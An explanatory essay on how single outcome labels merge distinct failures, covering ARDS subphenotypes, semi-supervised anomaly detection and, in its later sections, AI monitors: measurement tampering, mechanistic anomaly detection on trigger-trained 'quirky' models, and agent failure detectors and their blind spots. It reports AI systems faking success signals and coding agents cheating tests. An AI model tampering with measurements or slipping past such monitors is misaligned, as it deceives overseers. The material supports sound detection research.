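Reddy and colleagues' study put 18% of patients in the class with more inflammation. Their blood bicarbonate, which falls as acid builds up, averaged 17.5 mmol/L (standard deviation 4.3), compared with 24.2 mmol/L (4.2) for the other patients. As an illustration, if both distributions are normal, a bicarbonate of 18 raises a patient's probability of belonging to the inflamed class from 18% to 39%. In that class, 83% of patients received vasopressors, compared with 57% in the other, so the probability rises to 48% if the patient is also on vasopressors. These two measurements leave the patient's class uncertain, but 35 are usually enough to determine it. In the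 2014 analysis, patients' average probability of belonging to their assigned class was between 0.92 and 0.97.

Researchers choose the number of classes themselves, by fitting models with one class, two classes and so on and comparing the results. A common measure for this is the Bayesian information criterion, $-2\ln L + m \ln n$, where $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the model, $m$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of patients. Lower is better, and the second term penalises complexity. In ARMA the criterion kept falling, from 39,948 with two classes to 39,584 with five, so alone it favoured more classes. A separate test of whether an extra class improves the fit by more than chance supported two classes over one (p = 0.036) but not three over two (p = 0.59). A third class would also have contained only 46 patients in ARMA and four in ALVEOLI, so Calfee and colleagues chose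 two.

Choosing two classes took some judgement. In a later trial of 1,000 patients, the criterion again fell with every added class, and even the smallest class in the three-class model had 128 patients. The evidence that ARDS contains more than one class is stronger than the evidence that it contains exactly two.

Calfee and colleagues did not include death among the model's inputs. If they had, one class could have consisted largely of patients who died, and a difference in mortality between the classes would have meant nothing. Doctors also need to identify a patient's class early, before they know the outcome. Because every input predates the random assignment of treatment, comparisons of treatments within a class are still randomised. Outcomes still influenced the analysis indirectly, because the team chose the eight proteins partly for their known association with poor outcomes.

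### The same two classes in several trials

Calfee and colleagues fitted a model to each trial separately and found nearly the same two classes of patients in both. Patients in the hyperinflammatory class had more inflammatory proteins in their blood, lower blood pressure and more acidic blood than those in the hypoinflammatory class, and were more often on vasopressors.

The two classes appeared again in FACTT, the trial with 1,000 patients (Famous, Delucchi and colleagues, 2017, *Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome Subphenotypes Respond Differently to Randomized Fluid Management Strategy*). They also appeared in HARP-2, a British and Irish trial, in an analysis that used only 14 inputs (Calfee, Delucchi and colleagues, 2018, *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes and differential response to simvastatin*). In PHIND, Reddy and colleagues assigned patients to the classes with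 a quick test instead of a new latent class analysis.

| Cohort | Patients | Hyperinflammatory share | Mortality, hyperinflammatory | Mortality, hypoinflammatory | Deaths counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMA | 473 | 33% | 44% | 23% | 90 days |
| ALVEOLI | 549 | 26% | 51% | 19% | 90 days |
| FACTT | 1,000 | 27% | 45% | 22% | 90 days |
| HARP-2 | 539 | 35% | 39% | 17% | 28 days |
| PHIND | 490 | 18% | 51% | 28% | 60 days |

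All but the last of these cohorts come from randomised trials, which select their patients carefully. In *Latent Class Analysis-Derived Subphenotypes are Generalizable to Observational Cohorts*, Sinha, Delucchi and colleagues (2021) also found the classes outside such trials.

Grouping patients by what triggered their ARDS, or by the severity of their lung injury, would not have revealed the two classes. In FACTT, 49% of patients whose ARDS came from sepsis were hypoinflammatory and 51% were hyperinflammatory. In PHIND, the standard measures of lung function were almost identical in the two classes, but blood pressure, kidney function and liver function were all worse in the hyperinflammatory class.

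### Treatments that help one class and harm the other

A mortality gap shows only that one class is sicker. To find out whether the classes differ in cause, researchers reanalyzed the trials, comparing the treatments within each class. The table gives the share of patients who died. The last column gives the result of a test for interaction, which checks whether the treatment's effect differs between the classes by more than chance would explain.

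| Treatments compared | Hypoinflammatory | Hyperinflammatory | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher vs lower PEEP (ALVEOLI) | 24% vs 16% | 42% vs 51% | p = 0.049 |
| Restricted vs generous fluids (FACTT) | 18% vs 26% | 50% vs 40% | p = 0.004 |
| Simvastatin vs placebo (HARP-2) | 16% vs 17% | 32% vs 45% | p = 0.14 |

Higher PEEP was associated with more deaths in the hypoinflammatory class and fewer in the hyperinflammatory class. Across the whole trial, 29% of patients died on higher PEEP and 25% on lower, and the original analysis found neither better. The fluid trial also found no overall difference in mortality, although mortality differed between treatments by 8 to 10 percentage points within each class, in opposite directions.

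A reversal like this is better evidence of different causes than a benefit that is larger in one class. Sicker patients have more deaths to prevent, so a drug that works the same way in everyone can save more lives among them, but it would not harm the less sick. Simvastatin showed no reversal. Within the hyperinflammatory class, survival was significantly better with the drug (p = 0.008), but the interaction test was not significant, so the data are compatible with a similar relative benefit in both classes. Calfee and colleagues also report a highly significant difference in survival across the four combinations of class and treatment, but the mortality gap between the classes could produce that result even if simvastatin did nothing.

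The fluid figures in the table are the corrected ones from *ARDS Subphenotypes*. Famous and colleagues originally published the results with the two treatment groups swapped, which made restricting fluids appear to help the hyperinflammatory class. The corrected result contradicts what they had predicted before the analysis, which was that restricting fluids would help these patients because their damaged blood vessels would leak extra fluid into the lungs.

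The mistake has confused later work. *Longitudinal phenotypes in patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome* divided the FACTT patients in another way, and in the group that most resembled the hyperinflammatory class, 59% died on restricted fluids and 36% on generous fluids. The paper describes this result as inconsistent with Famous and colleagues, but the result agrees with their corrected figures. It suggests that these patients had too little blood in circulation. Both explanations sound reasonable but predict opposite effects, so a plausible mechanism adds little to the evidence from the trial. Because both analyses use the same patients, their agreement isn't a replication.

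Sinha, Delucchi and colleagues (2018), in *Latent class analysis of ARDS subphenotypes*, found the two classes in SAILS, a trial of another statin, rosuvastatin. Unlike simvastatin, rosuvastatin helped neither class. The two drugs may differ in their effects. *Baseline plasma IL-18 may predict simvastatin treatment response in patients with ARDS* reports that simvastatin, but not rosuvastatin, dampened one inflammatory mechanism in human immune cells in the laboratory. The simvastatin benefit may also have been a chance finding, and only a new trial can distinguish between these explanations.

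### What a mortality score leaves out

*ARDS Subphenotypes as a Guide to Therapy and Enrollment into Therapeutic Trials* objects that the original findings were neither new nor specific to ARDS, since doctors already knew that sicker patients die more often. This is a fair objection to the finding of a mortality gap, but it doesn't explain the treatment results as easily.

Hospitals have long used APACHE scores, which combine routine measurements to estimate how ill a patient is and how likely to die. Such a score resembles a monitor trained on an outcome label. If the classes were only another way of measuring severity, APACHE should also predict who benefits from which treatment. Calfee and colleagues found no sign of this for PEEP (p = 0.58 for mortality), and Famous and colleagues found none for fluids (p = 0.25 at 90 days). These tests could have missed a real interaction, but the results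 fit the idea that two patients with the same risk of death can need opposite treatments, and a mortality score can't distinguish such patients.

The class also cannot replace a mortality score. In PHIND, 45 of the 88 hyperinflammatory patients with a known outcome died, as did 111 of the 398 hypoinflammatory patients. A monitor that flagged only the hyperinflammatory patients would have a recall of 29% for deaths, a false positive rate of 13% and an AUROC of only 0.58. It would miss the 71% of deaths that occurred in the hypoinflammatory class. Real alerts use many more measurements and would do better, but the lower-risk class can still contain most of the deaths.

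### Making the classification cheap

Latent class analysis needs a large dataset and, in this case, proteins that hospitals don't routinely measure, so a doctor can't use it on a newly admitted patient. Researchers instead run it once on a few hundred or a thousand patients and use the results as labels to train a small logistic regression, which can then classify a new patient from only a few measurements.

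Famous and colleagues trained several such classifiers on FACTT and tested them on the two older trials. The AUROCs below measure how well each classifier separates the two classes, not how well it predicts death.

| Inputs | FACTT (training data) | ARMA | ALVEOLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleukin-8, TNF receptor-1, bicarbonate | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| The same plus vasopressor use | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
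| The same plus vasopressor use and air breathed per minute | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Only measurements from routine care | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The first two inputs are inflammatory proteins in the blood. Adding vasopressor use improved the result on the training data and worsened it on both other trials. The classifier that used only routine data did nearly as well as the others on FACTT but lost much of its accuracy elsewhere. It would be the most convenient, because a hospital could run it on existing health records without a new blood test, but on this evidence it is also the least reliable.

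When Famous and colleagues used the best classifier to define the classes, the fluid effect still pointed the same way in each class, but the interaction was no longer statistically significant. Some patients lacked the necessary measurements, which left 859 for the test. Misclassification also weakens the effect. The classifier had a recall of 87% for the hyperinflammatory class and wrongly assigned 7% of the other patients to it. With the class shares in FACTT, about 18% of the patients labeled hyperinflammatory are hypoinflammatory, and about 5% of those labeled hypoinflammatory are hyperinflammatory. If these errors are random, they shrink the 18-point gap between the two fluid effects to about 14 points, and a trial would need roughly two-thirds more patients to detect it. A simpler classifier can therefore reproduce the original classes with an AUROC of 0.95 and still be noticeably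 worse for choosing treatments.

The remaining obstacle was speed, because laboratories usually measure these proteins in batches, long after a decision about the patient is needed. In PHIND, staff at 30 hospital centres in the UK and Ireland used a benchtop machine that measures interleukin-6 and TNF receptor-1 in about an hour. A logistic regression combined the two values with bicarbonate. In earlier data, this regression had identified the classes with an AUROC of 0.94.

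The machine failed for 22 of the 512 patients. For the others, its class probabilities correlated closely (0.94) with those from standard laboratory tests, though it identified somewhat fewer patients as hyperinflammatory. The mortality gap remained after Reddy and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, APACHE score and blood oxygen, with odds of death 2.3 times as high in the hyperinflammatory class. Randox, which makes the machine, partly funded the study. In *Biological subphenotypes in severe acute hypoxaemic respiratory failure* (2026), Files, Matthay and colleagues tested rapid classification in the United States. In both studies, hyperinflammatory patients on high-flow oxygen were more likely to be put on a ventilator.

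PHIND shows that hospitals can identify the classes in time to act, but it compared no treatments. The PANTHER trial, which began recruiting in November 2025, compares treatments by determining each patient's class and then randomising patients within each class. UCSF's *Precision Medicine Adaptive Network Platform Trial in Hypoxemic Acute Respiratory Failure* reports that in the American part of the trial, equal numbers of patients get one of two drugs or usual care. A page from Ireland's health research funder, HRB's *A harmonized platform for randomized adaptive clinical trials*, identifies the drugs as simvastatin and baricitinib, an arthritis drug that acts on the immune system. PANTHER will therefore test the simvastatin finding directly. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Precision medicine Adaptive Network platform Trial in Hypoxaemic acutE respiratory failuRe* (2025), still listed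 it as recruiting in September 2026.

### Four classes of sepsis

Seymour and colleagues (2019), in *Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis*, used only routine hospital records to cluster 20,189 patients with sepsis into four classes. Patients in the alpha class needed the least vasopressor treatment. Those in the beta class were older, with more chronic illness and kidney trouble. The gamma class had more inflammation and lung trouble, and the delta class had more liver trouble and shock. Mortality at 28 days was 5% in the alpha class, 13% in beta, 24% in gamma and 40% in delta.

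Seymour and colleagues then simulated trials with different proportions of each class. For early goal-directed therapy, which uses fluids and drugs to reach fixed targets for blood pressure and oxygen supply, changing the proportions alone shifted the result from a more than 33% chance of benefit to a more than 60% chance of harm. Two hospitals could therefore run the same trial properly and reach opposite conclusions because they admit different patients. However, these are simulations from past data. Mortality also rises steadily from alpha to delta, so the objection that the classes mostly measure severity applies here too.

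A patient's inflammatory class may matter more than whether the diagnosis is sepsis or ARDS. Alipanah-Lechner, Neyton and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal multiomic signatures of ARDS and sepsis inflammatory phenotypes*, study inflammatory classes across both diagnoses and link particular molecular pathways to mortality. PHIND also classified 131 patients with severe breathing failure who didn't meet the definition of ARDS, and 17% were hyperinflammatory, almost the same share as in ARDS. Mortality was 27% among these hyperinflammatory patients and 21% among the rest of the 131, but the group was too small to show whether that difference is real. If the same process runs through several diagnoses, the usual labels separate patients who are alike, as well as grouping together patients who differ.

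### Separate diseases or parts of a continuum

Reddy and colleagues think that two classes are probably too simple and that patients more likely lie on a continuum. Latent class analysis can't settle this, because it will also divide a smooth but lopsided distribution into classes if two normal curves fit it better than one. The high class probabilities don't establish a clean split either, because the model assumes that measurements are independent within a class. If several inflammatory proteins rise and fall together within a class, the model counts much the same evidence several times and the probabilities come out too high.

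Patients can also respond to a treatment in opposite ways without having two separate diseases. Suppose that extra fluid helps patients more the deeper they are in shock, and harms those who are not in shock. Splitting that range in the middle produces two groups with opposite average responses, even though there is no natural boundary between them. The distinction is still useful because patients at the two ends need different treatment, but the best place to split depends on the treatment. PHIND classified patients as hyperinflammatory at a probability of 0.5 or more, a cutoff that Reddy and colleagues describe as arbitrary. A cutoff of 0.274 would probably have put more patients in that class.

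The number of classes also depends on the inputs. *Identification of distinct clinical phenotypes of acute respiratory distress syndrome* found three classes in routine data from 9,834 patients, and *Identification of four latent classes of acute respiratory distress syndrome* found four using the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen breathed in. In the three-class study, response to treatment differed by class in ALVEOLI and FACTT, with no strong difference in SAILS, as with the two-class model. This makes the treatment results look less like a product of one way of grouping patients, but chance could still explain them because the study reused the same trials.

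Patients can also change class. With a simple classifier, the hyperinflammatory share falls over the first 72 hours as the inflammatory proteins decline, although an earlier analysis found the classes stable over three days. This decline may partly explain why the share varies so much between cohorts. The share was about 40% in a trial that typically enrolled patients within eight hours, and 18% in PHIND, which accepted patients up to 72 hours after onset and also included some who were less ill. Reddy and colleagues recommend that trials of treatments for the hyperinflammatory class enrol patients within about 48 hours.

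## Anomaly detectors, with and without labelled examples

Training without failure labels is one way to avoid merging unrelated failures under a single label. An anomaly detector learns what normal cases look like and scores each new case by how far it departs from them. Developers often have a few labelled anomalies as well. Training on these usually improves detection of the labelled type, but it can reduce recall on other types far below what the detector achieved without failure labels.

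### Scoring by distance from normal

In the two-type example used earlier, successes centre on (0, 0), A failures on (3, 0) and B failures on (0, 3). A detector that scores each run by its distance from (0, 0), with a threshold of 3.03, flags 1% of successes and 55% of each failure type. The simplest probe trained on outcome labels caught 74% of A and 2% of B, and a pair of probes trained on labels by cause caught 67% of each. The distance detector catches fewer failures than the pair but, unlike the single probe, it catches many B failures. It would also catch 55% of B failures if they sat on the opposite side of the successes or had never occurred before, because its score ignores direction.

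However, measurements unrelated to failure also add to the distance. Adding eight random measurements to each run would lower recall from 55% to 26%, and adding 98 would lower it to about 5%. An image or a hidden state contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a practical detector has to learn which of them matter.

Deep SVDD, a widely used method, trains a neural network $\phi$ to do this. The network turns an input $x$ into a shorter list of numbers, and training adjusts its weights $W$ to bring normal cases close to a fixed point $c$:

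$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2, \qquad d(x) = \lVert \phi(x; W) - c\rVert$$

The second term keeps the weights small. Before this training starts, the developer trains the network to compress and reconstruct the inputs, then sets $c$ to the average of its outputs. The anomaly score is the distance $d(x)$. To make that distance small for all normal cases, the network has to keep what they share and discard what varies between them. The output for an anomaly should then be further from $c$, but the objective does not guarantee this. If the network has discarded the feature that makes a case abnormal, the case will look normal.

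### Adding a few labelled anomalies

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, extended the method to use labelled cases. Their version, Deep SAD, takes $n$ unlabelled cases, which it treats as mostly normal, and $m$ labelled cases, with $y = +1$ for normal and $y = -1$ for an anomaly:

$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{n+m}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x_i)^2 + \eta \sum_{j=1}^{m} d(\tilde{x}_j)^{2y_j}\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$$

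The constant $\eta$ sets the weight of the labelled cases. The loss term for a normal case is $d^2$, so training pulls the case towards $c$. For a labelled anomaly the term is $1/d^2$, so training pushes it away.

Ruff and colleagues chose this form because anomalies may share nothing except that they aren't normal, whereas an ordinary classifier assumes that members of a class are similar. Deep SAD requires the labelled anomalies to be far from $c$, but not close to one another. But the network can meet this requirement by learning only the features that separate the labelled anomalies from normal cases.

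The form of the penalty also determines which labelled anomalies affect training most. The slope of $1/d^2$ has size $2/d^3$, which is 64 times as large at $d = 0.5$ as at $d = 2$. An anomaly that lies among the normal cases therefore affects the network much more than one that is already far from $c$.

### When labels lower recall

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, tested how training on labelled anomalies of one type affects the detection of other types. They took datasets with several classes, treated one class as normal and one as the labelled anomaly, and kept the rest for testing. They set each detector's threshold at a 5% false positive rate and compared its recall on each class when trained with and without the labelled anomalies.

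One dataset contains recordings of cellular radio signals during normal use and during four kinds of attack, two narrowband and two wideband. Deep SVDD, trained only on normal recordings, detected 99% of both wideband attacks but only 3% and 2% of the narrowband ones. Ye and colleagues then trained Deep SAD on the same normal data plus 2,000 recordings of one narrowband attack. Recall rose to 99% on that attack and 93% on the other narrowband attack, but fell to 38% and 50% on the wideband attacks.

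If the four attacks are equally common, pooled recall rises from 51% to 70%, so a team that looked only at the pooled score would adopt the second detector. The improvement would look even larger to a team that tested only on the labelled attack, where recall rises from 3% to 99%.

Labelling a wideband attack instead made little difference. Recall on the wideband attacks was already almost perfect, and recall on the narrowband attacks stayed at 6% and 3%.

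The same contrast appears in a dataset of small photographs of clothing, with tops as the normal class. The table gives recall for Deep SVDD with no labelled anomalies and for Deep SAD with labelled shirts, sneakers or an equal mix of the two.

| Test class | No labels | Shirts | Sneakers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
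| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trouser | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 35% | 43% | 51% | 70% |

Labelling shirts, which look much like tops, raised recall on similar clothes but lowered it on boots from 92% to 29%. Labelling sneakers, which look quite different from tops, improved detection of other footwear and bags and left the rest almost unchanged. This fits the penalty in Deep SAD. Shirts start close to $c$, so pushing them away changes the network a lot, and features that helped detect boots may lose their influence.

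Labelling both shirts and sneakers as anomalies removed most of the harm, because nearly every test class then resembled a labelled one. Trousers resemble neither, and recall on them fell to 5%, even though average recall over the nine classes doubled. Recall on trousers also fell when shirts made up 90% or 10% of the labelled anomalies. A broader set of labels therefore helps detect anomalies similar to a labelled type, but average recall can hide failures on other types.

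The harm varies by detector. With labelled shirts, a detector that scores images by how badly it reconstructs them fell only from 98% to 90% on boots, but from 59% to 7% on trousers.

### Later tests of labelled anomalies

*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) confirms the problem for ordinary classifiers. A classifier trained on only some kinds of anomaly had an AUROC of 0.75 over all kinds, while one trained with stand-ins instead of real anomalies had 0.98. *AnoOnly* (2023) reports that detectors built on Deep SAD and trained on one, three or five anomaly types did worse on unseen types than on seen ones. This is weaker evidence of harm, since the labels could have improved detection of both groups by different amounts. Some researchers now test for the problem directly. *Anomaly Heterogeneity Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2023), for example, trains on as few as one example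 from a single anomaly class and tests on all the other classes.

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 detection methods on 57 datasets. With only 1% of the anomalies labelled, most methods that combine labelled and unlabelled data beat the best method without labels. This doesn't contradict Ye and colleagues, because the labelled anomalies in the benchmark come from the same mix as the test anomalies, whereas in deployment the labelled failures are the ones somebody has already noticed.

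Han and colleagues also created datasets in which all anomalies were of one type, such as points that break the usual relationship between measurements. On these datasets, the best label-free methods beat even methods trained with full labels. But no label-free method was significantly better than the others overall, so a developer would need to know the anomaly type in advance to choose the right method.

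The 1% figure also does not show how many examples a developer needs, since 1% of the anomalies in a large dataset can be many more examples than 1% in a small one. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) finds that labels help only above a minimum number of labelled faults, and that the best strategy depends largely on the total number of anomaly examples available for training.

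Two approaches are meant to keep the benefit of labels without limiting the detector to known anomaly types. *Explicit Boundary Guided Semi-Push-Pull Contrastive Learning for Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2022) draws the boundary from normal data alone and uses the labelled anomalies only to push cases beyond a margin. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) adds artificial anomalies to the real ones so that the anomaly class covers more than the known types. It reports that this can improve detection of both known and unknown anomalies.

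### Success for the wrong reason

All of these experiments assume that somebody can tell a normal case from an anomaly when testing. This assumption fails when a system makes a bad outcome look like a success. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases in which an AI system interferes with several measurements so that they all report success, though the desired outcome did not occur. Coding agents that pass tests by cheating are one example.

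In one of the four datasets, short Python programs start with a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" then act on the vault, and three readings show whether its contents are shiny enough, hard enough and called "Diamond". In one program, the protector adds an equally hard rock and overwrites the functions that return the shine and the name. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three readings stay positive.

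Roger and colleagues call such cases fake positives. In the harder part of the training data, half of the programs have three positive readings, and a fifth of those are fake. A monitor trained on the readings would learn to score the fakes as successes. Labels by cause would solve this, and a classifier trained on the true state of the vault does the task easily. But Roger and colleagues assume that nobody can obtain those labels for the hard programs, and that developers have only a trusted set of simpler programs, in which the readings are always right. The techniques they tried beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best achievable performance.

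In 2022, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more general approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. The detector records a model's internal processing on trusted cases, then flags outputs that the model produces in an unusual way. It needs no examples of failure and no theory of what might go wrong, so in principle it can flag a success that has the wrong cause.

A common score for this is the Mahalanobis distance. The developer collects hidden states on trusted cases, computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and scores a new hidden state $h$ by

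$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the mean, relative to how the trusted cases vary. Suppose two internal numbers have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9 across those cases. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second point is farther because the two numbers usually rise and fall together, and here they don't. Neither value is unusual alone.

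### Models that answer wrongly on cue

To test such detectors, researchers need a model whose failures have a known internal cause. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains Bob. For instance, when a prompt containing Bob asks whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the model answers according to whether the city is in the *eastern* hemisphere.

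Mallen and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the outputs of probes at every layer, using only Alice's easy questions. They then measured how well the Mahalanobis distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. With the best probes, the average AUROC was about 0.95, even though the detector used no examples of Bob's behaviour.

That result was partly inflated, because every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and a detector could score well just by noticing that the name was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) point this out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained new models with 16 names in each group and tested the detectors on names absent from the trusted set. On Mistral 7B, this made detection no better on any dataset except modular addition, and often much worse.

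Johnston and colleagues then tried many combinations of internal features and scores on Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1-8B. No detector worked across all models and tasks. The Mahalanobis distance on hidden states had a mean AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. A method that also used unlabelled data from the test set did better, with 0.94 and 0.79. Anomalies were easy to detect on the five arithmetic tasks, where AUROCs averaged over methods were between 0.86 and 0.97. For Llama on the other five tasks, these averages were between 0.42 and 0.53, which is about chance.

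Some of those poor results aren't due to the detectors. On three of the five tasks, Llama hadn't properly learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, so there was little to detect. On a fourth, about city populations, the correct answer was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and "false" for all of her hard ones. The detectors failed most clearly on the fifth task, judging whether a review is positive or negative. Both models had learned the faulty rule, but the detectors still averaged 0.53 for Llama and 0.49 for Mistral.

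Trying more detectors wouldn't necessarily fix this. Methods that score hidden states did well on largely the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between methods, and almost none of the detectors did well where the hidden states for the two groups of names were close together. A score based on how strongly each part of the network affected the answer was less correlated with the rest, but simply combining it with hidden states didn't improve results.

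The detectors did about as well on questions where both rules give the same answer as on questions where they differ, which supports the basic idea. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.79, respectively. So it flagged many correct answers that came from the faulty rule, which an outcome label would count as successes. But a detector that responded to the kind of name instead of the reasoning would produce the same pattern, and the experiment can't fully rule that out.

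### Agents that fail without an error message

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) applies a similar method to customer-service agents for a simulated airline and shop. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state. The agents often stop early with a polite reply and no error, so the failure is easy to miss.

Their detector reads the agent's hidden state $h_t$ before each action. It compares that state with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each of its $d$ numbers in successful runs:

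$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert$$

The run's score is its largest $z_t$. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this formula ignores correlations between the numbers. With 4,096 numbers, a full covariance matrix would have more than eight million distinct entries to estimate. Naagarajan and Streif call the detector label-free because it uses no failure labels, though somebody still has to identify the successful runs.

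On 165 runs by Llama-3.1-8B, the detector had an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.793 for a logistic probe trained on hidden states with success and failure labels. The two figures come from different kinds of test, so the gap does not by itself show that the labels did harm.

| Method | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from successful runs | Each success also helps define the reference | 0.842 |
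| Distance from successful runs | Reference leaves out the success it scores | 0.781 |
| Probe trained on outcome labels | Cross-validation on held-out runs | 0.793 |

A success used to compute the mean lies closer to it than a new success would, which lowers its score and raises the AUROC. Naagarajan and Streif report the AUROC for the distance both with each scored success included in the mean and with it left out, and they attribute the difference to this effect. With the scored success left out, the distance no longer outperforms the probe.

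The sample is also too small to rank methods this close together. Only 21 of the 165 runs succeeded, so each success contributes 1/21 of the AUROC. If one success moved from below every failure to above every failure, the AUROC would rise by 0.048, nearly the whole original gap between 0.842 and 0.793. Naagarajan and Streif note that their confidence intervals on this dataset were about 0.2 wide.

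In this sample, distance from a handful of successes separates the runs well above chance. The sample can't show that failure labels are useless, because the probe had only about 17 successes to learn 4,096 weights from in each round of cross-validation. Naagarajan and Streif acknowledge that many more labelled successes could change the result.

They also generated a larger set of 660 runs, 64 of them successful, on which the detector had an AUROC of 0.787 (95% interval 0.708 to 0.857). Counting the steps in a run gave 0.716, so some of the signal may simply be that failing runs last longer. After they removed the part of the score that transcript length could predict, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.679. This is better evidence that hidden states contain a useful signal, but they compared the detector with a trained probe only on the smaller set, so that comparison remains unsettled.

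### Failures that look normal and successes that don't

A detector trained without failure labels can also be much better at detecting one failure type than another. Among the 165 runs, the AUROC was 0.902 for the 82 failures in which the agent made a wrong change to the database, and 0.763 for the 62 in which it gave up or changed nothing. The pooled AUROC of 0.842 is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each type. In one of the wrong-change failures, the agent tried to exchange an order using an order number it had never looked up. The request looked ordinary, but the hidden state was far from normal.

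Failures that leave no visible error are harder to detect. In a combined set of smaller experiments, Naagarajan and Streif kept only the 73 failures in which no tool had returned an error, and the AUROC fell to 0.624. In a typical case, the agent looks up the customer's details, reasons about the request and hands the customer to a human without changing the reservation. Almost every step also occurs in successful runs, so a detector that measures distance from success has little evidence of failure. It would miss B failures in the two-type example for the same reason if they coincided with the successes.

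The detector can also make the opposite error and flag harmless novelty. Suppose the agent in that example starts to handle a new kind of task successfully, and these runs centre on (0, −3). The distance detector flags 55% of them, the same share as it flags of the real failures. A probe trained to detect A or B would flag almost none. Distance from past successes measures how unfamiliar a run is, but it doesn't separate bad unfamiliar runs from harmless ones. Robot detectors trained without failures have the same problem when the surroundings change.

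The tests on quirky models partly hide this weakness because they compare Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard ones, and the AUROC depends only on how the two sets' scores rank against each other. If Alice's hard questions also lie far from her easy ones, a threshold set on the easy questions could flag most of both sets, even with an AUROC of 0.95. Mallen and colleagues note that this could make it difficult to choose a threshold.

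Changes to the agent can also weaken detection. When Naagarajan and Streif made the airline agent's choices more random without updating the reference, the AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793. Building a new reference from the changed agent's successes brought it back to 0.814. The change to the agent was mild, and they recommend periodic checks and a separate reference for each deployment.

When failures are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. A detector that combined hidden states with text and tool errors caught 63% of failures at a 10% false positive rate. If 5% of runs fail, a quarter of its alarms are real, and if 1% fail, about one in 17 are. Naagarajan and Streif therefore suggest using such a detector to decide which runs a person reviews first.

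Those reviews could reduce the false alarms without any failure labels. Deep SAD already has a term that pulls labelled normal cases towards $c$, so a developer could add harmless runs that the detector had flagged as normal cases. This would not help detect the agent that politely gives up, because detecting that failure requires information beyond how unusual the run looks, such as whether the reservation in the database changed.

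## False factual answers from language models

A language model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is drawing on a real association, because Obama lived, taught law and began his political career there. A model that names a birthplace for someone absent from its training data has no such association, so it produces a plausible city. Developers call both answers hallucinations, a term for confident false statements that usually excludes deliberate lies. When developers train a monitor on answers labeled correct or incorrect, both of these answers are labeled incorrect.

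Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call the Chicago answer an associated hallucination and the invented birthplace an unassociated one. Their probes detected unassociated errors well and associated errors poorly, even when they trained a probe only on associated errors. The link between Obama and Chicago can easily lead to false statements. The paper itself gives one, that Obama studied in Chicago, as an example of a true statement that relies on the link.

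### Labelling errors by blocking attention

The labelling method is based on the account of factual recall in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). A language model has a hidden state for every token at every layer. When the model processes the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", its early layers add information about Obama to the hidden states at the name. In the middle layers, attention, which moves information between tokens, carries this information to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. The upper layers then extract the requested attribute, Honolulu.

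For each wrong answer, Cheang and colleagues block attention from the tokens of the person's name and measure how much the model's prediction changes. If the answer came from something the model associates with that person, the change should be large. They measure it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original distribution over next tokens, $P$, and the distribution after blocking, $Q$:

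$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\log_2\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose a model gives Chicago a probability of 80%, and blocking the name lowers that to 10%. If we treat all other answers as one outcome, the divergence is 0.40. If the model gives Portland 10% for an unknown person and blocking the name lowers that to 5%, the divergence is only 0.007.

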